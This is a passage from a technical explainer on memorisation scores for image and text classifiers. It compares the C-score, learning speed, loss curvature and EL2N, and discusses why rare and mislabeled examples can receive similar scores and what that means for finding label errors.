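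Computing the profile separately for every example and every size would require training more than two trillion networks on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues instead used nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and trained 2,000 networks for each. As in the subset algorithm, each network is used to estimate the profile for every example left out of its training set. At 70%, the profile is the second term of the subsampled memorisation score, so if the networks fit all their training labels, the score equals one minus the profile at 70%.

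At any one training-set size, many examples score near 0 or 1, where the score can't distinguish them, so averaging over sizes spreads them out. The table extends the toy case of interchangeable examples to the C-score.

| Group size | Leave-one-out score | Subsampled score (70%) | C-score (nine sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.83 |
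| 10 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.94 |

The leave-one-out score separates singletons from larger groups, and the subsampled score also identifies pairs. Only the C-score distinguishes a group of three from a group of ten. If all training-subset sizes were weighted equally, the C-score would be 1 − 1/*k* for a group of *k*.

The remaining 1/*k* is an equal share of the credit for teaching the network the group. It is also the example's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory that divides a joint result by averaging what each member adds to groups of every size. Feldman and Zhang justify their score partly by saying that, with subsets of half the data, it would be closely related to the Shapley value. However, they weight every subset equally in their argument, and most subsets contain about half the data. This weighting defines the Banzhaf value, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every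 subset size, as the C-score does.

For ImageNet, where training takes ten to a hundred times as much compute as on the CIFAR datasets, Jiang and colleagues used only one subset size, 70% of the training set. They had found that the single size that best reproduces the C-score ranking is 10% for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10 and 40 or 50% for CIFAR-100, so harder datasets need larger subsets. The published ImageNet "C-scores" are therefore held-out accuracies at a single size, which makes them much closer to subsampled memorisation scores than the CIFAR C-scores are.

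### Learning speed

Even the subset algorithm takes thousands of training runs, so researchers have looked for quantities they can record during a single run. Jiang and colleagues first tried distances, expecting an example to be easy if it lies close to others with the same label. Distances between raw pixels had rank correlations of at most about 0.15 with the C-score. Distances between a trained network's features did better, but the results depended heavily on how they measured distance.

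Learning speed worked much better. Examples that follow the same pattern push the network's parameters in similar directions, so the network should learn them sooner than an example that doesn't share a pattern with others. Jiang and colleagues recorded the probability that the network assigned to each example's given label and averaged it over all epochs (passes through the data) up to the current one. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between this average and the C-score peaked at about 0.9. Counting forgetting events gave a slightly weaker correlation that peaked later, because a network can only forget an example after learning it. A strong correlation was not guaranteed, because learning speed is measured on examples the network is training on, while the C-score is measured on examples it has never seen.

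Kozal and colleagues used a simpler version, the training step after which the network's prediction for an example stays correct. On CIFAR-100, its rank correlation with the subsampled score was 0.83. It correlated only moderately with their leave-one-out scores, as we would expect because those scores are noisy.

These correlations hold for networks trained in the usual way on ordinary images. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found a setting where the usual order reverses, and networks learn wrong answers faster than right ones in the first epochs. They trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 113. The training set was half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and a chosen share of its labels, 30% in one experiment, were replaced with random wrong answers. The reversal occurred with several training algorithms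 and in both small and large networks, and the gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong. Liu and Lu also report the same early order for a three-layer network on MNIST.

Learning speed would give the wrong ranking in such a run. Once a network has fit a pair with a wrong answer, the pair's memorisation score must be close to 1, but its early learning speed would make it look easier than a correctly labeled pair.

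The likely cause is *full-batch training*, in which every step uses the whole training set. Liu and Lu argue that each mislabeled example can then affect the parameters more than a correctly labeled one. Image classifiers normally train on small batches, and others have found that they then learn correctly labeled examples before mislabeled ones. Liu and colleagues gave a third of the MNIST training images random labels and trained a network with one hidden layer on small batches. It learned the correctly labeled images much faster, and its test accuracy peaked at around the 20th epoch, when it had fit those images but had barely begun to fit the random labels.

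The reversal is also brief, and Liu and Lu say that the two speeds don't differ drastically. Averaging over a long training run would mostly smooth out the reversal, so it matters more for measurements from the first few epochs. It still shows that learning speed can substitute for the memorisation score only under conditions where someone has checked it against retrained networks.

### Loss curvature

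Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure how sharply the network's loss curves around an example. They randomly shift every pixel slightly up or down and record how much the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to each pixel) changes. A large change means high curvature, which suggests that the network has fitted its output tightly around that one image. They average the result over several random shifts and over all epochs of a single training run.

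In a validation test, the measure's scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's published scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. A high cosine similarity is easier to achieve than a high correlation. It measures the angle between two lists of numbers without first subtracting their averages, so two lists of positive numbers have a positive cosine similarity even if they are unrelated. If two unrelated sets of scores are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, their cosine similarity is about 0.75.

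The similarity was even higher, 0.90 and 0.87, for the examples with the highest memorisation scores. This is weak evidence too. If those scores are all close to 1, the cosine similarity depends almost entirely on how uniform the curvature values are, and hardly at all on whether the two measures rank the examples alike. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't measure correlation for individual examples. A rank correlation would be more informative. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) cites later work by Zhao and Triantafillou, which found high correlations between memorisation and both curvature and learning speed.

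When the two measures disagree, curvature is sometimes more useful. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicated pairs with conflicting labels, such as the same picture labeled both "girl" and "baby". Feldman and Zhang's scores had not revealed these pairs. Garg and colleagues suggest that the networks used to compute those scores had not trained long enough to memorise everything, and that duplicates make subsampled scores unreliable.

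The subset algorithm would miss such pairs even with longer training. A network gives identical pictures the same answer, so it can match only one of the two labels. Suppose a network trained on both copies predicts each label half the time. If a network trained on the "girl" copy has a 0.7 chance of having also trained on the other copy, it predicts "girl" with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. Even if networks trained without the "girl" copy never predict "girl", its score can't exceed 0.65. That is too low to stand out among thousands of images with higher scores, even though a label in the pair must be wrong or incomplete.

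Curvature also ranks deliberately mislabeled images fairly high. When Garg and colleagues changed 1% of the CIFAR-100 labels, an example with a changed label had higher curvature than one with an unchanged label in 90.9% of random pairings. With 10% of the labels changed, the figure was 84.3%. Both tests used uniform random errors, which are the easiest kind to find.

Results from image generators give another reason for caution about individual scores. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing noise. Average curvature over the training images rose as the models began to copy them, but the curvature of a single image did not predict how often the model copied it. A measure can therefore follow memorisation across a whole model and still fail to rank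 the examples. The result does not refute the use of curvature for classifiers, because copying an image is a different kind of memorisation from fitting a label.

### EL2N and the 1,015 examples

The *EL2N score* (short for "error L2 norm") takes even less compute. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (*Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, 2021) take the list of probabilities that a network assigns to the classes and subtract the ideal list, which has 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. The score is the length of the resulting vector, averaged over about ten networks trained for only 10 or 20 epochs. It is 0 for a confident correct answer and about 1.41 for a confident wrong one. They designed the score to find training data that can be dropped, and they could discard the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest scores without losing test accuracy.

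They also compared EL2N with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores for 1,015 CIFAR-100 images and found no correlation. This appears to contradict the results for learning speed, since EL2N in effect measures how poorly a network has learned an example by an early epoch.

The choice of images may explain the lack of correlation. Feldman and Zhang selected 1,015 high-influence pairs on CIFAR-100, and every training image in those pairs had a memorisation score of at least 0.25. Paul and colleagues say only that Feldman and Zhang provided the values, but since the number of images matches, these are very probably the same examples. If so, the comparison covered only about 2% of the 50,000 training images and left out all the typical ones with scores near 0. A measure can separate typical images from memorised ones very well and still show no correlation within the memorised group.

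The selection would also have removed most mislabeled images. To qualify, an image had to raise the accuracy on a test image with the same label by at least 15 percentage points, and a mislabeled image will rarely do that. The result is therefore weak evidence against EL2N as a general substitute, but it suggests that EL2N can't rank memorised examples against each other.

### Manipulated scores

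All these methods assume that nobody has chosen the data to influence the score. Do and colleagues consider a market in which sellers earn more for examples with high memorisation scores, because such examples are assumed to be more valuable. They showed that a seller can raise the scores by distorting images while keeping their labels, without access to the rest of the dataset or knowledge of how the buyer computes the score. The most effective distortion raised scores based on curvature, on learning speed and on retrained networks, although each retraining estimate used only 100 networks.

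The effect on the retrained scores was strongest when the seller altered only a few images and weakened as the number grew. One plausible reason is that many images distorted in the same way begin to form a subpopulation, so a network can learn each from the others. Small changes that only pushed an image towards the boundary between two classes had almost no effect.

The score still measures memorisation correctly in these attacks. A network can't predict the label of a badly distorted picture without training on it, so the picture's high score is correct. The mistake is to treat the score as a measure of value. A distorted picture of a cat has a correct label, but it is an artificial outlier that resembles nothing the classifier will later have to classify.

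## Which examples are memorised, and what they do for accuracy

A memorised example improves accuracy only if it helps the network classify new inputs. A distorted cat picture and a photograph of a rare breed can both have memorisation scores near 1, but only the photograph of the rare breed is likely to help. Researchers have estimated how much memorised examples contribute by removing them and retraining, and by searching for test images that networks classify correctly because of a particular training image.

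### How many there are and what they look like

In Feldman and Zhang's subset experiments, about 32% of the ImageNet training images, or roughly 410,000, had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images, or 36% of the training set, scored above 0.25. Far fewer MNIST images had high scores, as they expected, since the digits vary little and each class has many examples.

They also displayed images with scores near 0, 0.5 and 1 from classes such as "bobsled" and "bee". Some of the images near 0 are clearly typical, while those near 1 are atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled. They judged this by eye and did not count each kind, so we don't know what share of the high-scoring images have wrong labels and can only estimate a rough upper limit. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, and Volkov and colleagues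 later found about 12%. If the training labels were wrong as often, and every mislabeled image scored above 0.3, mislabeled images would make up about 19% of the high-scoring images by the first estimate and 38% by the second. Most of the high-scoring images would still have correct labels, though many of those might be ambiguous.

The images with the lowest C-scores are a similar mixture. Jiang and colleagues found many ImageNet pictures among them in which the object is barely visible or can only be inferred from context. On the CIFAR datasets, networks sometimes predicted the labels of the lowest-ranked images less often than chance, even after training on 90% of the data. More data can make an ambiguous image harder to classify, because the network learns more firmly that such pictures belong to another class. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who begin to say "goed" as they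 learn the rule for regular verbs.

Most classes have a dense core of similar pictures and a tail of rare or ambiguous ones. The size of the tail varies between classes, and is smaller for school buses than for car wheels. In ImageNet, pictures of the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid, are nearly uniform, while those in the class "projectile" are very diverse.

### Removing the high scorers

Feldman and Zhang measured what memorised images contribute by removing every image at or above a given score, retraining, and comparing the result with removing the same number of images at random. Removing the 32% of ImageNet images that scored at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, and removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. They suggest that random removal lowers accuracy less because most of the removed images are easy and add little to what the network learns from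 the rest.

As a group, the memorised images therefore help accuracy more than average. But 3.4 points is only about 1,700 of the 50,000 test images, so the networks lost one correct answer for every 240 or so images removed. A small minority of the removed images could account for the whole loss. Some of the others probably lowered accuracy, since the group included mislabeled images. The measured loss is the benefit of the useful images minus the harm from these.

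The value of an example also depends on which others are in the training set, so individual values don't add up to the value of a group. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023), a thesis that measures how much unique information each example provides, found that removing highly memorised examples lowered accuracy substantially, while sometimes up to 90% of the uninformative ones could be removed without any loss. But some uninformative examples became highly informative once others were removed. We would expect this with two similar pictures of a rocking chair, since either can be removed without loss only if the other stays.

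Jiang and colleagues got a different result on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. When they removed the examples with the lowest C-scores, test accuracy rose at first and fell only after they had removed about 10,000. Their explanation is that mislabeled examples typically rank lowest, followed by rare examples with correct labels, so removal takes out useless examples before it starts to take out useful ones. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing the lowest-ranked images was no better than removing random ones.

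An experiment with artificial errors supports the first half of this explanation. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked all the images by learning speed, a substitute for the C-score that takes less compute. They had changed the labels of more than 95% of the images in the slowest-learned quarter. Random errors are the easiest kind to find, however, so the real errors in SVHN may be less clearly separated from the rare examples.

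Accuracy on SVHN rises as long as each further batch of removed examples was doing more harm than good, so the point where it starts to fall doesn't separate wrong labels from rare examples. A batch of 70 mislabeled and 30 rare digits could do more harm than good overall, and removing it would discard 30 valid examples. The curve can help estimate how many examples to remove for the best accuracy, but it can't show which of them have wrong labels.

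Removing hard examples can thus lower accuracy on ImageNet and raise it on SVHN, because the two datasets contain different mixtures of atypical and mislabeled examples. This makes it harder to test a score by removing the examples it ranks highest. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) assume that examples with high self-influence are outliers, and one of their checks measures how performance changes when these are removed. If accuracy falls, the scores may be poor, or they may be accurate on a dataset where most high-scoring examples are rare but valid.

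### Test images that depend on one training image

Beyond a group effect, Feldman's long-tail theory predicts that a memorised example from a rare subpopulation should help with test examples from the same subpopulation. Feldman and Zhang searched for such pairs of training and test images. A pair qualified if both images had the same label and the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

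| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Nearly nine in ten of the affected test images on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had only one training image with this much influence. These lone training images matter most for the theory because they should be the hardest to tell from outliers and mislabeled examples.

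Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Over 100 training runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 points of the 2.54-point overall drop. The removed images had helped almost exclusively with those test images. By comparison, removing a random 30% of the training set lowers accuracy by about 3.8 points, so removing a random 2% would probably lower it by no more than a quarter of a point.

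This is stronger evidence than the ImageNet removal test, because it identifies both the training images that helped and the test images they helped with. But the 2.54 points probably overstate how much these training images improve accuracy in general, because Feldman and Zhang chose them for their effect on this test set. A new test set from the same source would contain images similar to other memorised images, and removing the same 1,015 would probably lower accuracy by less.

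For the same reason, an image that appears in no pair may still be useful. At least 17,000 of the 18,099 memorised CIFAR-100 images had no strong influence on any test image with the same label. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, says memorised examples can lack influence because they are noise or because they are so rare that no test example belongs to their subpopulation. The second reason must be common because test sets are small. CIFAR-100 has five training images for every test image, so a subpopulation expected to have one training image is expected to have only 0.2 test images. On ImageNet, the figure is about 0.04. A mislabeled image and a valid one with no relative in the test set would look the same in this search.

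Strong influence doesn't prove that a label is right either. Suppose a training photograph and a test photograph show the same tiger, and both have the label "leopard". Memorising the training photograph would raise measured accuracy on the test photograph, and the two could meet all three conditions for a pair.

### Near-duplicates

Feldman and Zhang found that the strongest pairs of training and test pictures, those with influence above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. Such pairs result from how people collected the data and are particularly common in CIFAR-100. They are the least interesting pairs, because a network that memorises a training picture will naturally do well on a copy of it, and that is little evidence of how it would do on new pictures.

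Near-duplicates can't explain most of the pairs. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and the images in those pairs look very similar but mostly don't come from the same set of photographs. Feldman and Zhang picked the pairs they displayed by a fixed rule, to avoid choosing flattering ones. They don't report how far accuracy would have fallen in the removal test with the near-duplicates set aside, so the share of the 2.54-point drop that reflects real subpopulations is unknown.

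Becker and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from ciFAIR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 in which Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicated test images with new ones. A training penalty that suppressed image-specific detail did less harm on ciFAIR-100 than on the original dataset. Becker and colleagues conclude that duplicates account for at least part of the apparent benefit of memorisation on CIFAR-100.

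### Text, and training without labels

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks: deciding whether a film review sentence is positive or negative (the dataset SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and which of ten topics a question belongs to (Yahoo! Answers). For each example, they calculated how the model's probability for the given label would change if the example had slightly less weight in training. This approximates self-influence and requires only one trained model, rather than retraining without each example.

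On all three tasks, removing the highest-scoring examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. On SST-2, accuracy fell by 1.44 points when the top 30% were removed and by 0.70 when a random 30% were removed. The small losses are unsurprising because the model, DistilBERT, had learned from a large body of text before this training began.

Zheng and Jiang also tested whether the examples with high memorisation scores were atypical, using annotations that mark each phrase in SST-2 as positive or negative. Positive phrases made up 35.8% of the average negative sentence in the top tenth by memorisation, compared with 23.2% for all negative sentences and 14.9% for the bottom tenth. In the average positive sentence, they made up 74.0% in the top tenth and 94.5% in the bottom tenth. Many of the top sentences praise a film before condemning it, or the other way round. In SNLI, one of the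 top examples depends on knowing that an iPod is an mp3 player, a pair of terms that occurs only once in the training data.

The phrase count can't separate rare sentences from mislabeled ones. A glowing review labeled "negative" would also contain many positive phrases, so it would look like an extremely atypical negative review. Zheng and Jiang found that the words responsible for a high score tended to point towards the other class, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative review. In a mislabeled review, nearly every word would do this.

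One way to exclude wrong labels is to study training that doesn't use labels. In *self-supervised* learning, a network learns general features from unlabeled images, and researchers then test how well those features serve other tasks. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compared removing the most memorised images from such training with removing random ones. Removing the memorised images hurt performance more on every classification dataset it tested, and also when the network learned to estimate the depth of a scene. No image in this training can be mislabeled, so the results support the view that rare images are useful in their own right. The experiment didn't measure how useful high-scoring images are in a labeled dataset, where some of them have wrong labels.

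### Suppressing memorisation instead of removing examples

When researchers remove an example, the network loses everything it could have learned from that example, including features unrelated to memorising its label. Becker and colleagues instead kept all the examples and penalised the network if a random label prediction head could identify individual training images from the network's features.

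On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, while training accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100, it left training accuracy unchanged and lowered test accuracy, even when it was weak. A second network design gave the same result on CIFAR-100, so the dataset seems to matter more than the network. Becker and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes a network towards features that many images of a class share. These features reflect the class when there are plenty of images, but may be accidents of the sample when there are few. In line with this, the penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large fraction of the dataset.

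Accuracy fell most on rare classes. In ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with deliberately few training images for some classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. Feldman and Zhang had predicted that limiting memorisation, including by compressing a model or protecting privacy, would disproportionately harm under-represented groups.

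These experiments are weaker evidence about memorisation scores than they appear. The average score is roughly the generalisation gap, so it fell on ImageNet, where the penalty narrowed that gap. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy but not training accuracy, so the average score must have risen. This means those networks relied more on having trained on each example. The CIFAR-100 result therefore shows that networks can lose accuracy when their final features hold less detail about individual images, but it can't show that they lose accuracy when they memorise fewer labels.

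The gain on ImageNet is also hard to interpret. The penalty acted on the last layer, and some of the image-specific detail moved to earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalised every layer, they suppressed this detail throughout the network, but test accuracy did not improve.

### Combining rare features

The search for pairs assumes that a memorised image helps with test images that resemble it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorised examples can also help with cases unlike anything in the training set, provided the model can combine what it learned from several such examples.

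They prove this for a linear model, which adds up a contribution from each feature in the input. Some features are common and many are rare, and most training examples contain at most one rare feature. The model can learn the common features' contributions from examples that have no rare features, then find a rare feature's contribution by subtraction. For example, if the task is to add up symbols, and 3, 4 and an unfamiliar symbol make 14, the symbol must be worth 7. Once the model has learned the values of two rare symbols, it can add up a sum that contains both, even if they never appeared together in training.

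Noise and errors in the training labels carry over to predictions on new cases. If the label noise has variance σ², a new case with *t* rare features, each seen once in training, has an expected squared error of about *t*σ², up to a logarithmic factor. Similarly, if the sum above had the label 17 instead of 14, the model would take the symbol to be worth 10 and would be off by 3 in every later sum that contained it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation can hurt when rare features are mislabeled, or when they occur alongside other features or labels only by chance.

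They found a similar effect in neural networks trained to add the values of three images. Most of the images were MNIST digits, but ten were handwritten characters from another dataset, Omniglot, each with a value from 0 to 9 and each shown only once in training. The test cases contained two of these characters. Networks that processed the three images separately and then combined the results had a test loss of 0.14 to 0.18. With strong weight decay, which stopped them from fully memorising the training data, the loss rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer onward had a loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay. Memorisation therefore helped only when the design allowed the network to combine what it had stored.

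The test cases reused the exact character images from training, so the experiment shows that networks can recombine memorised items but does not test whether they would recognise a new drawing of the same character. Strong weight decay also changes more than memorisation, so part of the difference may not be due to memorisation.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a related result in which a language model first learned associations by rote. Further training then gave the memorised relation a meaning, and the model could generalise from a single association. Feldman and Zhang's search could miss such benefits, because one rare example may slightly improve accuracy on many test cases that look nothing like it.

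### Scientific images and misleading shortcuts

Whether hard examples are worth keeping can also depend on the form of the data. *Anatomy of a failure* compares networks trained to detect tumours in the same prostate tissue, using either colour images of stained tissue or infrared images with ten wavelength bands. The researchers ranked the training tiles (small sections of the images) by several measures of hardness, including how late the network learned a tile and how often it forgot it. They then removed the hardest 5% and retrained.

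The networks for stained tissue had memorised more of these tiles, and their test accuracy stayed relatively stable without them, while the infrared networks gained 2.36 points. Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the difference, since both kinds of image show the same tissue. The researchers argue that the infrared networks fit the hard tiles by relying on misleading patterns shared across many tiles, and that removing the hard tiles disrupted those patterns. The evidence is limited because accuracy varied widely between groups of patients and the hardness ranking was not a memorisation score.

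Memorisation can also hide a misleading shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues distinguish harmless memorisation, in which a model learns the true pattern and memorises only the leftover noise, from harmful memorisation, in which it memorises examples instead of learning the pattern. Suppose almost all the chairs in a training set are indoors. A network could learn to recognise rooms instead of chairs and memorise the few outdoor chairs as exceptions. Once it fit all its training labels, further training would do little to teach it what a chair looks like. The outdoor chairs would have high memorisation scores and correct labels, but removing them would make the problem worse, because no remaining example would contradict the shortcut.

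## Why a rare example and a mislabeled one can get the same score

A photo of an outdoor chair and a photo of an outdoor fence mislabeled "chair" would both have high memorisation scores if networks that weren't trained on them classified both as fences. When networks fit all their training labels, the score depends only on how often these held-out networks predict "chair", not on which other classes they predict, how much they agree on one, or whether the prediction or the label is correct.

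The table uses invented figures to show how much this leaves out. The dataset is like CIFAR-10, with ten classes of animals and vehicles. Each class column gives the share of networks trained without the picture that predict that class. The score is one minus the share for the given label.

| Case | Picture | Given label | Horse | Deer | Dog | Cat | Other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
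| (a) rare, correct | horse seen from directly above | horse | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| (b) rare, correct, resembles another class | spotted foal among trees | horse | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| (c) wrong label, common group | ordinary deer | horse | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| (d) wrong label, rare | deer seen from directly above | horse | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
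| (e) systematic error | moose, in a dataset that labels most moose "horse" | horse | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| correct neighbour of (e) | another moose | deer | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Pictures (a) to (d) have nearly the same score for different reasons. The networks were trained on too few overhead views to recognise the horse in (a), so their predictions vary. They misclassify the foal in (b) as a deer. They classify the deer in (c) correctly, but its label is wrong. The label in (d) is also wrong, and the networks can't identify what the picture shows.

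The full predictions would separate (a) from (c), because 93% of the networks agree on a different class for (c). They wouldn't separate (a) from (d), or (b) from (c), since each pair has almost identical predictions. The networks are wrong about the foal and right about the deer, but someone has to look at the pictures to tell. The class the networks predict most often is still useful as a candidate for the correct label.

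Real datasets contain pictures like the foal. Northcutt and colleagues show several that their algorithm flagged as possible label errors but in which reviewers found no error, including pictures of part of an antique sewing machine and of a straw used as a pole in a miniature village. The reviewers' corrections were also occasionally wrong, even when all five reviewers agreed.

Becker and colleagues view the score as a measure of generalisation. This fits correctly labeled pictures, where a high score means that the networks failed to generalise, but a high score for a mislabeled picture often means that they succeeded. If *p* is the share of held-out networks that predict the true class, a correctly labeled picture scores 1 − *p* and a mislabeled one scores at least *p*. If the networks classified every new picture correctly, only mislabeled examples would have high scores. Rare and mislabeled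 pictures can get the same score because networks make mistakes on rare pictures and because wrong labels can teach the networks the wrong answer.

### Systematic errors that score low

The moose in (e) is mislabeled as a horse, but it scores only 0.08 because the networks learned to call moose horses from other mislabeled examples. The one correctly labeled moose scores 0.95. Anyone looking for label errors among the highest scores would flag that moose and miss the mislabeled ones.

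A mislabeled picture's score depends on how many similar pictures share the error. Suppose a share *q* of the moose have the label "horse", and held-out networks return the two labels in the same proportions. Each mislabeled moose then scores 1 − *q* and each correctly labeled one scores *q*. If 10% have the wrong label, the mislabeled moose score 0.9 and the others score 0.1, so the errors stand out. If 90% do, the scores are reversed.

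Correctly labeled and mislabeled images should get about the same score when a random half of the images in a class are mislabeled. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) deleted all the images in one CIFAR-10 class and gave its label to a random half of the images in another class. A network can't predict from an image which of the two labels it was given, so every image in the two classes should score about 0.5, whether its label is right or wrong.

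In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 experts to check 13,450 photographs of wild animals from ImageNet's validation set. The experts found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong, and that at least half the images were mislabeled in 16 of the 269 classes. Of the 50 images labeled "black-footed ferret", an endangered and mostly nocturnal species, only one or two are correct (the paper gives both figures). Almost all the others show domestic ferrets photographed indoors. A network trained on images with this mix would learn to call domestic ferrets black-footed ferrets, so the wrong labels would have low memorisation scores.

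Errors shared by a minority are easier to find. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 22% of the images labeled "crane" show herons and egrets, and many of these birds belong to one species that has its own ImageNet class. An egret labeled "crane" therefore resembles many pictures labeled "egret", which should give it a high score.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters and invoices. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Yet the best published model matches the given labels on 98.8% of the test pages, so most of the errors must be of the hidden kind.

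If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong, as in the rest of the data, this model must repeat nearly nine in ten of the errors. It disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels, so its predictions match wrong labels on at least 9.3% of the test pages. The model didn't train on these pages, so its held-out accuracy on wrong labels is high. Checking every page where the model disagrees with the label would find at most about 11% of the errors.

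Copies explain part of this. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, and the model could have memorised the wrong label from that copy. But if errors are equally common among the other test pages, the model must repeat at least 82% of the errors on those pages too. A shared error lowers the memorisation score whether the model learned it from one copy or from thousands of similar pages.

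In this audit, a label is "wrong" if it doesn't fit criteria that Larson and Leach wrote themselves because RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of the categories. Some of these labels may follow a consistent convention in the original labeling that differs from the new criteria.

### Detection rates and base rates

Measures of this kind do find many wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then identified more than 95% of those images by learning speed alone.

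The share of high-scoring examples that are mislabeled depends heavily on the dataset's error rate. Suppose that in a dataset of 10,000 examples, 1% are mislabeled, 10% are rare but correctly labeled, and only these two groups score high. A reviewer would check 1,100 examples and find 100 errors, or one in eleven. One percent is a little above the error rate in CIFAR-10's test set, which Northcutt and colleagues put at 0.54% and Guo at 0.8%. If 12% of the labels were wrong, as Volkov and colleagues found for ImageNet's whole validation set, and the share of rare examples stayed at 10%, just over half of the high-scoring examples would be errors. At the 6% that Northcutt and colleagues had estimated for that set, three in eight would be.

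By the same calculation, if there are ten rare examples for every mislabeled one, a reviewer needs a second test that is more than ten times as likely to flag a mislabeled example as a rare one for most of the examples it flags to be mislabeled. A test that is only five times as likely would flag two rare examples for each mislabeled one.

In the experiment with 25% wrong labels, the measure's success could be mostly due to the large number of mislabeled images. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) count about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 MNIST images with C-scores below 0.5 in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*. They may have swapped the two figures, since MNIST is the easier dataset. If CIFAR-10 has 1,000 rare images, 750 of them keep their correct labels. A measure could rank these 750 and the 12,500 mislabeled images above everything else, but in random order. Then 94% of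 its top 12,500 images would be mislabeled, even though the measure can't tell the two kinds apart. With 5,000 rare images, the figure would be 77%. The reported 95% is therefore good evidence of separation only if CIFAR-10 has many rare images.

Researchers often test with even more errors. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) follows earlier work in changing 60% of the labels when every wrong class is equally likely, and 30% when each class has one fixed wrong class. Its test with the fewest errors, 10%, is more demanding in another way, because each chosen image gets the wrong label to which a model trained on the clean data assigns the highest probability. Networks trained without the image will predict that label more often than a random wrong one, so the image's memorisation score will be lower.

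A common summary of detection results is the AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen mislabeled example as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. It doesn't depend on the number of errors, but it can hide the same problem. Suppose that 10% of the correct examples are rare, and that a measure ranks mislabeled and rare examples above all others but can't tell them apart. A mislabeled example then always ranks above an ordinary one and ranks above a rare one half the time, so

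AUC = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

This result is better than any Maini and colleagues got from measures recorded during ordinary training, such as learning time and forgetting events. Those measures reached AUCs between 0.58 and 0.90 on CIFAR-10 with 10% random errors. A measure with a high AUC separates wrong labels from ordinary examples, which make up most of the data, but it may still confuse wrong labels with rare examples.

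A more direct test is to vary difficulty and label noise separately. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, created five levels of each. They made examples harder by giving a class fewer examples, making its examples more varied, or altering images to bring them closer to the boundary with another class. They added noise by replacing labels at random, with a higher probability at each level. Greater difficulty and greater label noise moved measures such as loss and confidence in the same direction. The exception was a measure they designed, the distance between an example's features and the average features of its class midway through training, which grew with label noise but not with difficulty. They did not test memorisation scores, and they changed the difficulty of whole classes instead of creating rare groups within them. But several of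 the measures they tested resemble the learning-speed measures that researchers use in place of memorisation scores.

### Errors that people make

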